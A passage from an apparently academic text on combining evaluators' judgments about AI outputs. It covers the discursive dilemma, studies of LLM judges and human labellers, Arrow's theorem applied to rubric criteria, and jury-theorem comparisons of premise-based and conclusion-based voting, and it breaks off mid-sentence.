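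An example, which is not Miller's, illustrates the difficulty. Evaluator 1 accepts advice if it is both accurate and respectful, evaluator 2 if it is accurate, and evaluator 3 if it is either. When all three agree on the parts, a majority accepts the advice exactly when it is accurate. "Acceptable if and only if accurate" therefore looks like the group's own connection rule, but it no longer holds once the evaluators disagree about the parts.

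| | Accepts if | Accurate? | Respectful? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | both | yes | no | no |
| Evaluator 2 | accurate | no | no | no |
| Evaluator 3 | either | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | | yes | no | no |

The group now finds the advice accurate and rejects it. If evaluators 1 and 2 swap their part verdicts, evaluator 2 accepts the advice, evaluator 1 still rejects it, and the majority verdict becomes acceptance. The same three sets of part verdicts lead to opposite results, depending on who gives which. That cannot happen when everyone shares a connection rule, because each set of part verdicts then determines the direct verdict of whoever gives it. A developer who stores part verdicts without recording who gave them loses information that the direct majority depends on.

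Requiring unanimity does not always make a group's verdict on the whole follow from its verdicts on the parts. Suppose evaluator 1 requires advice to be both accurate and respectful, evaluator 2 requires only accuracy, and the group accepts a proposition only if both evaluators do. If both find the advice accurate but disrespectful, evaluator 1 rejects it, so the group does too. If evaluator 1 instead finds it respectful while evaluator 2 still does not, both accept it, so the group does too. The group's verdicts on the parts are "accurate" and "not respectful" in both cases, but its verdict on the whole changes.

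Miller's main addition to the theory is that the discursive dilemma does not depend on a shared doctrine. It persists even when people can reason as they like, without a rigid legal rule like the one in the court example. Miller also points out that the model resembles the usual way of choosing political representatives. On that reading, the theorem suggests that no voting procedure except unanimity can guarantee representation that reflects the electorate's opinions. Plain preference comparison has a similar structure, with AI answers in place of candidates. The winning answer may lack the qualities that most evaluators wanted, even if every evaluator voted sincerely.

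### Personal rules and official rules

Most oversight schemes have an official connection rule, which the developer writes into the rubric, but the evaluators may not hold it. Two terms from Endriss's *Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints* (2018) can describe this mismatch. A *rationality constraint* limits the answers an individual may give, and a *feasibility constraint* limits the answers the group may end up with. In one of his examples, five councillors vote on three projects without thinking about the budget, and each project wins a majority, but the town can afford only two. Endriss describes Miller's model as one where each person may have a different rationality constraint.

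For the case where everyone is subject to the same rationality constraint, Endriss proves exactly when majority voting is certain to respect the feasibility constraint. Two conditions must hold:

- The rationality constraint must imply the feasibility constraint.
- Every requirement in the feasibility constraint that ties three or more answers together must follow from a requirement in the rationality constraint that ties together at most two.

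The original advice example violates the second condition, because the rule "If the advice is accurate and respectful, it is acceptable" connects three answers and does not follow from anything simpler in the evaluators' shared rule. Disagreement about values violates the first condition. If evaluators may reasonably call disrespectful advice acceptable, they may all do so at once, and their unanimous judgment then contradicts the rubric. Larger panels and supermajority thresholds do not prevent this.

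### What 21 model judges agree about

The theory does not predict how often real evaluators agree on the parts but disagree on the whole. The largest body of evidence comes from language models that act as judges. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models which answer was better in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. In separate queries, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy. These verdicts on the parts do not imply approval, since more warmth, for example, can make an answer worse.

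The models answered every attribute question twice, with the two answers being compared shown in opposite orders, which took 182.7 million queries. The researchers kept a verdict on an attribute only if it was the same both times. For their main comparison, they also dropped two small models that picked whichever answer came second about 80% of the time.

Pairs of the remaining 19 models agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. For example, one user asked for the best home workout routine. Answer A explained that the best routine depends on the person and recommended seeing a doctor and a trainer, while answer B listed exercises. All 19 models rated B more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable verdict on insight rated A more insightful. Overall, eight models chose A and eleven chose B.

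To see whether the models weigh attributes differently, Cao and colleagues fitted a connection rule to each model's own choices:

P(model j chooses A) = σ(bⱼ + wⱼ · dⱼ)

Here dⱼ is the model's verdict on attribute j, which is +1 if A has more of the attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the model gave no stable verdict. The weight wⱼ is the attribute's influence on the overall choice, bⱼ is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose A is more concise, B has more depth, and the constant is zero. A model with a weight of 2 on conciseness and 1 on depth gives the pair a score of +1 and chooses A with a probability of about 73%. If we swap the weights, it chooses B with the same probability.

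The fitted weights differed between models (average correlation 0.609) but were stable within each model (reliability of at least 0.911 between halves of its data). When the researchers used the same majority verdicts on the parts for every model, the correlation was still only 0.575. For instance, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

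Another of their tests comes closest to the advice example. For each pair of models, they selected the cases where both gave stable verdicts on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The two models still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% where they disagreed on at least one attribute. When the test required 40 shared attributes, the rate fell from 14.5% to 7.5%. Some of the disagreement at 20 attributes may therefore come from differences that a shorter list misses, but the stricter requirement also selects different pairs of answers, which may be easier to judge.

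### Where the agreement is weakest

The 85.9% figure overstates how much the models agree on the parts. It covers only the 22% of attribute comparisons on which both models gave stable verdicts. If we use only the first of each model's two readings, agreement on attributes between models that chose different winners drops to 69.5%. On cases matched for this comparison, the models then agree about as often on attributes (76.5%) as on winners (76.7%). The filter also removes unstable attribute verdicts but not unstable overall verdicts, because the models gave each overall verdict only once.

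Agreement also varies widely between attributes. Across all 21 models, pairs that disagree about the winner agree 92.5% of the time about which answer is wordier and 91.5% of the time on harmfulness. They agree only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy, 66.0% on whether the final answer is correct, and 68.4% on the quality of the strategy, where chance would give 50%. Agreement tends to be lower on the attributes that most influence the models' choices. It averaged 76.8% for the most influential quarter of attributes and 87.1% for the least influential quarter.

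A further test suggests that the parts matter at least as much as the weights. A model's own part verdicts and weights predicted its choices 82.2% of the time. Using another model's weights lowered the figure to 79.9%, and replacing the part verdicts lowered it to 73.9%. Cao and colleagues warn that the two replacements differ in size, so the test cannot show which source of disagreement is larger. Still, the results make it hard to believe that the models reach the same part verdicts and differ only in how they weight them.

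### Seven people and 23 pairs of answers

In a small experiment from the same study, seven human raters judged 23 pairs of answers, 21 of which the researchers had selected because the models disagreed about them. Each rater chose a winner and then compared the answers on two or three attributes. On the 21 disputed pairs, two raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time.

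One user asked why the second batch of pancakes browns faster. Answer A explained in a single sentence that the pan is already hot. Answer B also mentioned leftover batter and oil and the type of pan. All seven raters found A more concise and B's explanation deeper, but two preferred A and five preferred B. They split two to five again on a request to complete a rhyme, though all seven agreed on which answer was more hedged and which was more direct. On a question about kitchen mixers, they agreed on three attributes but split three to three, with one abstention.

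These cases show that people can agree on the parts and disagree on the whole, but not how often they do. The researchers chose both the attributes and the pairs, and they picked pairs that would make the differences easy to inspect. Conciseness and directness are also easier to see than accuracy. On the two control pairs the pattern reversed, with 100% agreement on the winner and 84.7% on the attributes.

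A list of attributes can also leave out the one that people disagree about. One user asked for a reminder in 30 minutes to pick up milk. The first answer explained that the system has no concept of response time and offered instructions for setting an alarm, and the second promised the reminder. All seven raters found the first more open about its limitations and the second more direct, but they split three to four on which answer they preferred. Nobody asked them whether the promise was true. If the system could not send reminders, some raters may have preferred the second answer because they believed it could. The raters would then have disagreed about a fact, but it would look like a disagreement about values because the fact was not on the list.

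### Changing the weights and leaving the part verdicts alone

If evaluators mostly agree on the parts, a developer might change only the connection rule. Cao and colleagues tried this by fitting new weights for the 87 attributes to each dataset's labels, which came from human choices, AI choices or benchmark answers. They fitted the weights on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 models improved.

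One dataset accounts for a good part of this gain. In the sample from RM-Bench, the correct answer was always the plain one and the wrong answer the elaborate one, so length and formatting were almost enough to predict the label. Agreement there rose from 65% to 94%. Without that dataset, the average gain is 3.99 percentage points instead of 5.49. The gain was 4.98 points on the eleven datasets whose labels record preferences, and only 1.82 on the five remaining benchmarks. On JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness, agreement fell by 2.35 points.

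So new weights helped most where the labels recorded what someone preferred, as expected if the connection rule varies with the audience. The same attribute can count for an answer in one dataset and against it in another. Choosing the wordier answer matches 79% of the labels in the Nectar dataset, but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K.

On four of the models, the researchers also compared fitting new weights with fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, and with instructing the model to judge by the six most influential attributes. With 256 labels per dataset, new weights did better than fine-tuning on all four models. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better on three. Instructing the model worked less well than fitting weights for the same six attributes on three models, and about equally well on the fourth. A rubric that lists criteria without weights leaves the trade-offs between them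 to the model, so much of the connection rule remains open.

Even with the new weights, more than a quarter of the verdicts differed from the labels. Matching a set of labels also does not make a connection rule right, because someone has to choose whose labels to use.

### Asking whether a feature is present and asking whether a rule is broken

People can also depart from a connection rule they have been given. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple codes, each with three features that count as violations, and collected 2,000 images or comments for each code. They recruited 3,373 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned them to different conditions.

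In the *descriptive* condition, participants answered only whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. The researchers then applied the code to each participant's answers. In the *normative* condition, participants read the code, judged whether the item violated it, and then marked which features justified their judgment. Twenty people judged each item in each condition. The verdicts derived from the descriptive answers contained more violations than the normative judgments in all four settings, although the two methods should have given the same results, since any one feature was enough for a violation.

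| Setting | Features that break the rule | Extra violations in the derived verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing in an office or school | high skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | under 8 points |
| School meals | high sugar; much fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | large; not well groomed; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
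| Comments on a forum | negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | under 8 points |

The last column gives the average difference in the share of participants whose answers amounted to a violation. The two conditions differed significantly on 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals, and on 63% of the meals where the descriptive answers were divided.

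Majority voting on the parts did not cause this gap, because the researchers applied the rule to each person's answers before pooling anything. Pooling would also have made the derived verdicts more lenient, as with the three moderators, but here they were stricter.

The part verdicts themselves had changed. For 11 of the 12 features, participants in the normative condition were less likely to mark the feature as present. To check whether normative participants differed only because they had more context, Balagopalan and colleagues gave context to another group of descriptive participants, telling them, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school. The gap between derived and direct verdicts remained in all four settings, and for meals and dogs the added context made no significant difference. It also didn't matter whether participants gave their judgment before or after the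 features, or whether the question was about violating the code or complying with it.

Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested how well they predicted the normative judgments. Those trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Using descriptive labels reduced accuracy as much as adding errors to 20 to 40% of the training labels or removing at least half of the data. On the forum comments, switching from descriptive to normative labels improved a small text model by 5.5 points, while keeping the descriptive labels and switching to a larger model gave an improvement of 2.1 points. The differences on this dataset were not always statistically significant.

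The experiment compared different groups of people, so it does not show that any one participant would have contradicted herself. The researchers also chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary photographs or comments, more of which are clear cases.

### Weights, exceptions and the sense of the question

In the example at the start of this section, evaluators 2 and 3 found the advice disrespectful but acceptable. They could have had quite different reasons, and a developer cannot tell from their answers alone what those reasons were.

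Evaluator 2 may give respect little weight. If so, she should judge similar advice the same way, and a developer could learn her weights from enough of her verdicts. The stable weights of the 19 models are evidence that evaluators can differ like this. But those weights may also reflect other differences, because the analysis used only which answer had more of an attribute, not how much more. Two models with the same priorities could both find B deeper, one by a little and the other by a lot, and choose different winners, which might make their fitted weights differ.

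Evaluator 3 may accept the rubric in general but make an exception here, perhaps because he thinks it is dangerous for the woman to stay at home. Fixed weights can't reproduce this, because respect counts fully in one request and hardly at all in the next. Cao and colleagues suggest that this variation between requests may explain why fine-tuning overtook new weights once it had enough labels. The developer can write a known exception into the connection rule, for instance by allowing advice that departs from the person's wishes if it explains why, but nobody can list all the exceptions in advance.

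An evaluator may also understand "respectful" differently in the two questions. She may mark the advice as disrespectful because the last paragraph is blunt, without meaning that it is disrespectful in the sense that matters for the rubric. Similarly, a skirt can be short without being short enough to break a dress code. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that the consequences of an error change the standard. Wrongly reporting a violation may harm a person, while wrongly calling a skirt short just misdescribes it, so people give close cases the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations.

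The shift in 11 of the 12 features fits this explanation better than it fits different weights, because participants who merely gave short skirts less weight could still have called them short. The shift does not rule out exceptions, though. Participants were asked to give the features as reasons for their judgment, so someone who excused a short skirt had little reason to mark it.

People may also adjust their view of the facts to support a verdict they are already forming. The psychologist Keith Holyoak and others have found this effect in studies of legal reasoning. Balagopalan and colleagues doubt that it explains their results, since their rule was simple and the order of the questions made no difference. The seven raters chose a winner before they judged the attributes, so it could have affected them. But it should have made raters who chose different winners disagree more about the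 attributes, and on the disputed pairs these raters still agreed on 89.9% of the attribute comparisons.

The right fix depends on the cause of the disagreement. If evaluators weigh the parts differently, the developer has to decide whose weights to use, and rewording the sub-questions will change little. If they make exceptions, the form should let them report that the rule gives the wrong result in a particular case. If they understand a sub-question differently once a rule depends on it, the developer should show them the rule when asking, because mentioning the setting was not enough in the experiment with the four codes. To tell these causes apart, researchers could collect part verdicts and a direct verdict from the same people and, where the two conflict, ask whether they would rather change a part verdict, the connection rule or their judgment of the whole.

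## Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

The discursive dilemma needs several evaluators. A single evaluator can still run into trouble if she has to rank several outputs by more than one criterion. Suppose she compares three pieces of advice for the woman with failing eyesight, and her criteria rank them like this:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
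| Respect | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

She decides to prefer whichever answer is better on more criteria. A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and respect, and C beats A on respect and clarity, so no answer is best. No reward model could reproduce her choices, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* introduces its subject with the same three rankings, held by three people. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that other ways of combining rankings have serious defects too.

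### The four conditions

Arrow considered rules that take each voter's ranking of the options and return one overall ranking, which may contain ties. He proved that with at least two voters and three options, no such rule satisfies four conditions that all look reasonable. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to scientists who choose between theories by criteria such as accuracy and simplicity. Each criterion takes the place of a voter, and its ranking is the order in which the theories satisfy it. For someone who evaluates AI outputs, the conditions become:

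- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule returns a ranking however the criteria rank the outputs.
- *Unanimity* (also called weak Pareto): an output that is better on every criterion ranks higher overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two outputs depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no criterion such that the output that is better on it always ranks higher overall.

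Without unanimity, a developer could reward an answer that is worse on every criterion. Without independence, whether answer A ranks above answer B could depend on which other answers the system happened to produce.

Two criteria are enough to cause the problem. Suppose output A is more accurate than output B, B is more respectful than A, and the evaluator ranks A at least as high as B. Now add C, which is worse than B on both criteria but more respectful than A. By unanimity B ranks above C, so A must also rank above C, even though A beats C only on accuracy. By independence, A must then rank above C whenever it is more accurate and less respectful. This holds even for a tiny gain in accuracy and a huge loss of respect, because rankings do not record the size of a difference. Repeating the argument with the outputs in other roles extends this to every pair, which makes accuracy a dictator.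 If the evaluator had first ranked B above A, the same steps would have made respect the dictator.

One could let a single criterion be the dictator and use the others only to break ties. Okasha considers this for scientists who put fit with the data first, but objects that data contain noise, so a theory may fit slightly better only because it has matched the errors. Similarly, if an overseer puts accuracy first and fact-checkers make mistakes, a small and possibly spurious difference in accuracy would override any loss of respect, however large.

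The theorem does not apply to a choice between two outputs, where counting the criteria that favor each one works. But developers usually draw their pairs from a larger pool of outputs, and combining the pairwise results can produce a cycle. Asking for only the best output instead of a full ranking does not solve this in general, because similar theorems hold for any method of choosing that meets some further reasonable requirements.

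### How the theorem relates to judgment aggregation

In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) derive Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties from a more general theorem about judgments. They treat a ranking as a set of answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Is A better than B?" The answers are consistent if they form a ranking, so anyone who says that A is better than B and B is better than C must also say that A is better than C. The majority answers in the opening table form a cycle, so they are inconsistent, like the court's.

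Their general theorem, which Dokow and Holzman also proved independently, gives the conditions under which independence and unanimity force dictatorship. Comparisons between three or more options always meet these conditions, but the court's questions do not.

The criteria also play different roles in the two problems. In the discursive dilemma, accuracy is a question that people answer about one output. In the multi-criteria version of Arrow's theorem, accuracy takes the place of a voter, and the questions are comparisons between outputs. Even one evaluator working alone may face this second problem, so hiring more evaluators does not remove it.

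Dietrich and List's derivation covers only rankings, not scores that show how much better one option is than another. They also leave open whether anyone can do the reverse and treat judgment aggregation as a case of preference aggregation. The natural options to rank would be complete sets of answers, but each evaluator would then have to rank all the possible sets instead of just giving her own.

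### Cycles in a benchmark

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for these failures in real data, with performance measures as the voters and language models as the options. Their main source was HELM, a framework that records several measures for each model, here on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU with 57 subjects. In formal logic, three older models had these results:

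| | Accuracy | Time | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 bytes |

Faster and shorter count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by only 0.08 seconds and about a sixth of a byte, and its accuracy is 25 percentage points lower.

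Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but violates independence, because adding a model can reverse the order of two others. In high school world history, Claude-3-Opus came third of 15 models by average rank, and GPT-3.5 came fifth. The researchers then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of those two, only Claude-3-Opus dropped in the ranking for time. Claude-3-Opus fell to fifth overall, behind GPT-3.5. Adding one model caused a reversal like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

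Cycles occurred in 51 of the 57 subjects, but a subject counted if any three of six measures produced a cycle among any three models, and 22 models make 1,540 possible trios. Gordienko and colleagues also tested 3,486 settings, each combining one of 83 groups of models with one of 42 sets of measures. Across all settings and subjects, comparing models in pairs by how many measures favored each gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

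That high rate is largely due to the choice of measures. Four of the six were slightly different ways of scoring accuracy. When a set contained two of these and one measure of efficiency, the ranking was consistent 99.94% of the time, because the two near-copies nearly always determined the majority. With one measure of accuracy and both measures of efficiency, the rate was 80.84%. A rubric whose criteria conflict is more like this second case.

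Some patterns of rankings rule out cycles. Rankings are *single-peaked* if we can arrange the models along a line so that, on each measure, models rank lower the further they are from the top model in either direction. With an odd number of measures, the pairwise majorities then form a consistent ranking and satisfy Arrow's other conditions, as Duncan Black proved in 1948. In the exam on human ageing, for instance, one version of GPT-4 lay between a more accurate but slower model and a faster but less accurate one, and ranked above each of them on two of the three measures.

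In 1,426 of the 3,486 settings, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. This was true of 411 of the 415 settings that used only measures of accuracy, but of 1,015 of the 3,071 that included time or length. In another collection, OpenML, the researchers compared seven classification programs by accuracy, training time and prediction time. None of the 80 datasets gave single-peaked rankings, but 40 gave a consistent majority ranking, and in 61 one program beat every other. So although picking only the best option does not avoid Arrow's theorem in general, it often works in practice.

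### Whether criteria can rank outputs in every order

Okasha used Arrow's theorem to challenge a claim by Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Kuhn held that scientists share criteria but may weigh them differently, so there are many acceptable rules for choosing a theory and no way to single one out. If Arrow's conditions apply, no rule is acceptable.

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, replies that criteria do not vary freely enough for the theorem to apply. Different data can change which of two theories fits better, but not which is simpler. In Morreau's small model of science, with seven theories and two criteria, an unrestricted domain would contain more than two billion combinations of rankings, but at most 511 of them can occur. Some criteria for AI outputs, such as length, are rigid in the same way, since the shorter of two given answers would still be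 shorter if the facts were different.

In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) accepts that some criteria are rigid, but points out that the impossibility can still hold with far fewer combinations of rankings than Arrow assumed. He reports a partial result by the economist John Weymark for two criteria, one rigid and one free. If neither criterion allows ties, some rule satisfies the remaining conditions, but among any three options there is at least one pair on which a single criterion always decides.

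Morreau also proves a variant of the theorem that can hold even when some criteria are rigid, provided that the criteria order different sets of options in enough different ways. This variant is more relevant to oversight, because a developer applies the same rubric to thousands of requests. The lengths of two answers never change, but the longer answer will be the more accurate one only for some requests. If the rubric must treat two pairs of answers alike whenever the criteria rank them alike, it has to handle many different combinations of rankings.

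Whether a ranking should depend only on the criteria is disputed. The philosopher Susan Hurley, who applied Arrow's framework to a single person's values in 1985, argued that the weight of a criterion can depend on circumstances that the criteria leave out. In her example, the best policy maximises total welfare, except where this would leave someone below a minimum level of resources or a disabled person below a minimum level of welfare. In those circumstances, equality counts for more. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, answer that the example merely lacks a criterion, such as the number of people below the minimum. They think that once the list of criteria is complete, the ranking should depend on nothing else.

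The evaluator who excused disrespectful advice because staying at home was dangerous raises the same issue. On Hedden and Nebel's view, the rubric should have included the woman's safety, and he has not changed the weight of respect. Their view is a good reason to revise a rubric when exceptions come up, but a developer has to grade outputs before the list of criteria is complete.

### Scores instead of rankings

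The economist Amartya Sen attributed Arrow's result to how little information rankings contain. They do not show how much better one option is than another, or how one voter's gain compares with another's loss. Sen proposed combining scores instead. Okasha applies this idea to criteria and finds that scores avoid the impossibility only if they are at least partly comparable across criteria.

Suppose the evaluator marks accuracy and respect out of 10. Answer A gets 8 and 3, and answer B gets 6 and 6, so B wins by 12 points to 11. If she marks accuracy out of 20 instead, without changing her mind about either answer, A gets 16 and 3, B gets 12 and 6, and A wins by 19 to 18. Adding the scores makes sense only if a point of accuracy is worth a known number of points of respect. If the overall ranking must stay the same however we rescale each criterion separately, Arrow's impossibility result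 still applies, even though we can compare the gaps between scores on any one criterion.

Multiplying scores requires less comparability across criteria. With the original marks, the products are 24 for A and 36 for B. After the change they are 48 and 72, so B wins both times. This works if no score is negative and every scale has a true zero, since we can then compare percentage gains across criteria. Okasha's example is Bayesian reasoning, which ranks hypotheses by multiplying each one's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Percentages make sense for probabilities, but it is less clear what "twice as respectful" would mean when comparing two answers.

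*Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) explores another kind of input, grades, for evaluating scientific theories. If "good" stands for the same level of merit on every criterion, an evaluator can rank outputs by their worst grade, and this method satisfies the score versions of all four of Arrow's conditions. She needs to know that "good" for accuracy is better than "fair" for respect, but not by how much.

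Adding the grades, multiplying them and taking the worst one can produce different rankings of the same outputs. Okasha concludes that richer information leads from Arrow's problem back to Kuhn's, where many rules are acceptable and there is no basis for choosing one.

### Criteria on different kinds of scale

A rubric may combine criteria that are measured in different ways. The time it takes to read an answer has a true zero, ratings of its tone might have meaningful gaps but no zero, and originality might allow only a ranking. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about such mixtures. It assumes that scores may be comparable within a group of criteria but never between groups, and that very small changes in the scores never reverse a clear overall preference. Under these conditions and others similar to Arrow's, one group of criteria determines the whole ranking, and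 the others do not even break ties.

Sen's way around Arrow's theorem looks weak for criteria, because Hedden and Nebel doubt that different criteria are comparable at all. Comparing how courageous a person is with how honest she is seems nonsensical to them. They instead reject the requirement that the ranking stay the same whenever someone rescales the scores of one group.

Hedden and Nebel argue that a change of unit and a change in the things measured can alter the numbers in the same way. If one observer's figures for the size of some objects are twice another's, the observers may disagree about the objects, or the first may be using half-inches and the second inches. A ranking should not depend on the choice of unit, but it may well depend on a real doubling. They therefore apply the rule to the quantities themselves, such as a length of five inches, rather than to the number five.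 Changing the unit then does not change the rule's input, so the reason for the requirement disappears.

In the example with two answers, marking accuracy out of 20 changes the unit. The evaluator can halve the weight of each accuracy point, and B again wins by 12 to 11. A weight therefore has to change when its unit does. Hedden and Nebel show that such trade-offs are possible but do not recommend any particular ones.

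### What rubric weights compare

Additive scoring assumes that these exchange rates exist. If they do, a weighted sum gives a consistent ranking, respects unanimity, compares two outputs using only their own scores, and lets every criterion count. However, the weights in a rubric may not determine how much each criterion counts.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that equal weights can give criteria very unequal influence. They study rubrics that a language model applies as judge. For each criterion, the score D is the logarithm of the probability that the judge answers "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability that it answers "no". The *reward gain* of criterion k is the difference between the average scores of answers that truly meet it and answers that do not:

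Δₖ = E[Dₖ | criterion met] − E[Dₖ | criterion not met]

If the criterion has weight wₖ, meeting it adds wₖΔₖ to the total on average, so its influence also depends on how decisively the judge scores it. When Mistral-7B judged a dataset with known correct labels, the gains Δₖ averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. If one answer meets a single criterion with a gain of 31 and another meets two criteria with gains of 13 each, the first will typically score higher under equal weights, although it meets fewer criteria.

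Fan and colleagues tried to fix this by rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, but the results mostly got worse. They rescaled using the correct labels, which a developer would not normally have. The share of answer groups the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26% on this dataset, and from 14.87% to 12.39% on a harder one, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random error in that criterion's scores.

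Unequal gains can favour the better answer, so they do not always cause mistakes. The original scores ordered 99.00% of pairs correctly when the gains favoured the better answer, compared with 86.44% when they favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues propose a method that leaves the gains unequal but limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers. It ranked answers more accurately than the other methods they compared.

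The gains were unequal even with plain yes-or-no marks, which seem to put every criterion on the same scale, because the judge recognised some criteria more reliably than others. These marks also produced many ties, and only 31.41% of groups on the first dataset were entirely correct.

In all these tests, the correct ranking put the answer that met more criteria first, which assumes that every criterion matters equally. Better scoring could make a rubric's weights work as the developer intended, but it could not show which weights to choose. An evaluator who thinks ignoring the woman's wishes is worse than writing two unclear sentences needs unequal weights, which the judge's scores don't provide.

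## Accuracy, reasons and legitimacy as grounds for choosing a procedure

A developer who has settled the criteria and the connection rule still has to decide which verdict to use when the derived verdict conflicts with the direct one. If an output is acceptable or unacceptable regardless of what the evaluators think, the obvious choice is the procedure that is right more often.

The starting point is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a group voting on a single yes-or-no question. Suppose each member is right with the same probability p, above one half, and the members' errors are independent. The majority is then right more often than any one member, and the probability that it is right approaches 1 as the group grows. For three members, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

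m = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is 0.6, m is 0.648.

### Two criteria and evaluators who are right 60% of the time

Suppose that advice is acceptable if and only if it is both accurate and respectful. Three evaluators each judge each criterion correctly with probability 0.6, independently across evaluators and criteria. For now, we treat respect as a matter of fact, like accuracy.

If the advice meets both criteria, the derived verdict is right only if both majorities are right, which has probability m², or 42%. In a direct vote, an evaluator accepts the advice only if she is right about both criteria, which has probability p², or 36%. Substituting 0.36 for p in the formula gives only a 30% chance that a majority accepts the advice.

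If the advice meets neither criterion, the derived verdict is wrong only if both majorities are wrong. The probability of that is (1 − m)², or 12%, so the derived verdict is right 88% of the time. A single evaluator wrongly accepts the advice with probability (1 − p)², or 16%, so she is right 84% of the time, and a majority of three is right 93% of the time.

The same method gives the results for advice that meets only one criterion and for larger panels. The last column assumes that each criterion holds half the time, independently of the other.

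| Evaluators | Procedure | Both hold | One holds | Neither holds | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Premise-based | 42% | 77% | 88% | 71% |
| 3 | Conclusion-based | 30% | 85% | 93% | 73% |
| 11 | Premise-based | 57% | 81% | 94% | 78% |
| 11 | Conclusion-based | 17% | 97% | over 99% | 78% |
| 101 | Premise-based | 96% | 98% | over 99% | 98% |
| 101 | Conclusion-based | 0.2% | over 99% | over 99% | 75% |

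The conclusion-based procedure is slightly more accurate with three evaluators, the two are almost equal with eleven, and the premise-based procedure is much more accurate with 101. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, found this pattern more generally, with the premise-based procedure usually more accurate but the conclusion-based procedure sometimes better. *Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of the article, traces the exceptions to small groups, low competence and strict standards that few candidates meet. Its example is a university that grants tenure only to people who are good at both teaching and research.

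The overall figures can mislead because three quarters of the outputs in this example are unacceptable. A developer who rejected everything without asking anyone would be right 75% of the time. That is more accurate than either procedure with three evaluators, and with 101 evaluators the direct vote amounts to essentially the same policy. List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, makes this objection to Bovens and Rabinowicz's measure. He compares a procedure that always rejects to a medical test that always comes back negative, which is nearly always right about a rare disease but useless for finding it. He prefers to report separately how often a procedure accepts what it should accept and how often it rejects what it should reject.

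### Being right by mistake

Much of the direct vote's accuracy comes from errors that cancel out. If the advice is accurate but disrespectful, an evaluator who judges it inaccurate but respectful still correctly rejects it. This can happen only when the advice is unacceptable, because accepting good advice requires judging both criteria correctly.

Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also count how often each procedure is right for the right reasons. The premise-based procedure is right for the right reasons when the majority verdict on each criterion is right, and the conclusion-based procedure is when most evaluators are individually right about both criteria. With three evaluators and p = 0.6, the probabilities are 42% and 30% respectively, whichever criteria the advice meets. When the advice meets neither criterion, the conclusion-based procedure is right 93% of the time, but for the right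 reasons only 30% of the time.

On this measure, the premise-based procedure can never do worse than the conclusion-based one. If a majority of evaluators are right about both criteria, a majority are right about each. The reverse does not hold, because the majority who are right about accuracy may not be the same people as the majority who are right about respect.

How much it matters that a correct verdict rests on correct reasons depends on how the developer uses it. A filter that only blocks or releases outputs works equally well if its verdicts are right by mistake. A developer who uses the verdicts on the premises to repair the system needs those to be correct too, or they will repair the wrong part. Bovens and Rabinowicz note a similar division among philosophers. Some define knowledge as true belief held for the right reasons, and the premise-based procedure is the better source of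 that. Others define it as true belief that comes from a reliable method, in which case a direct vote on the conclusion is sometimes better.

### What larger panels can and cannot fix

When an output meets all k criteria, an evaluator accepts it with probability pᵏ. By the jury theorem, a large panel that votes directly will almost certainly accept the output if pᵏ is above one half, and almost certainly reject it if pᵏ is below. The direct vote therefore succeeds only if

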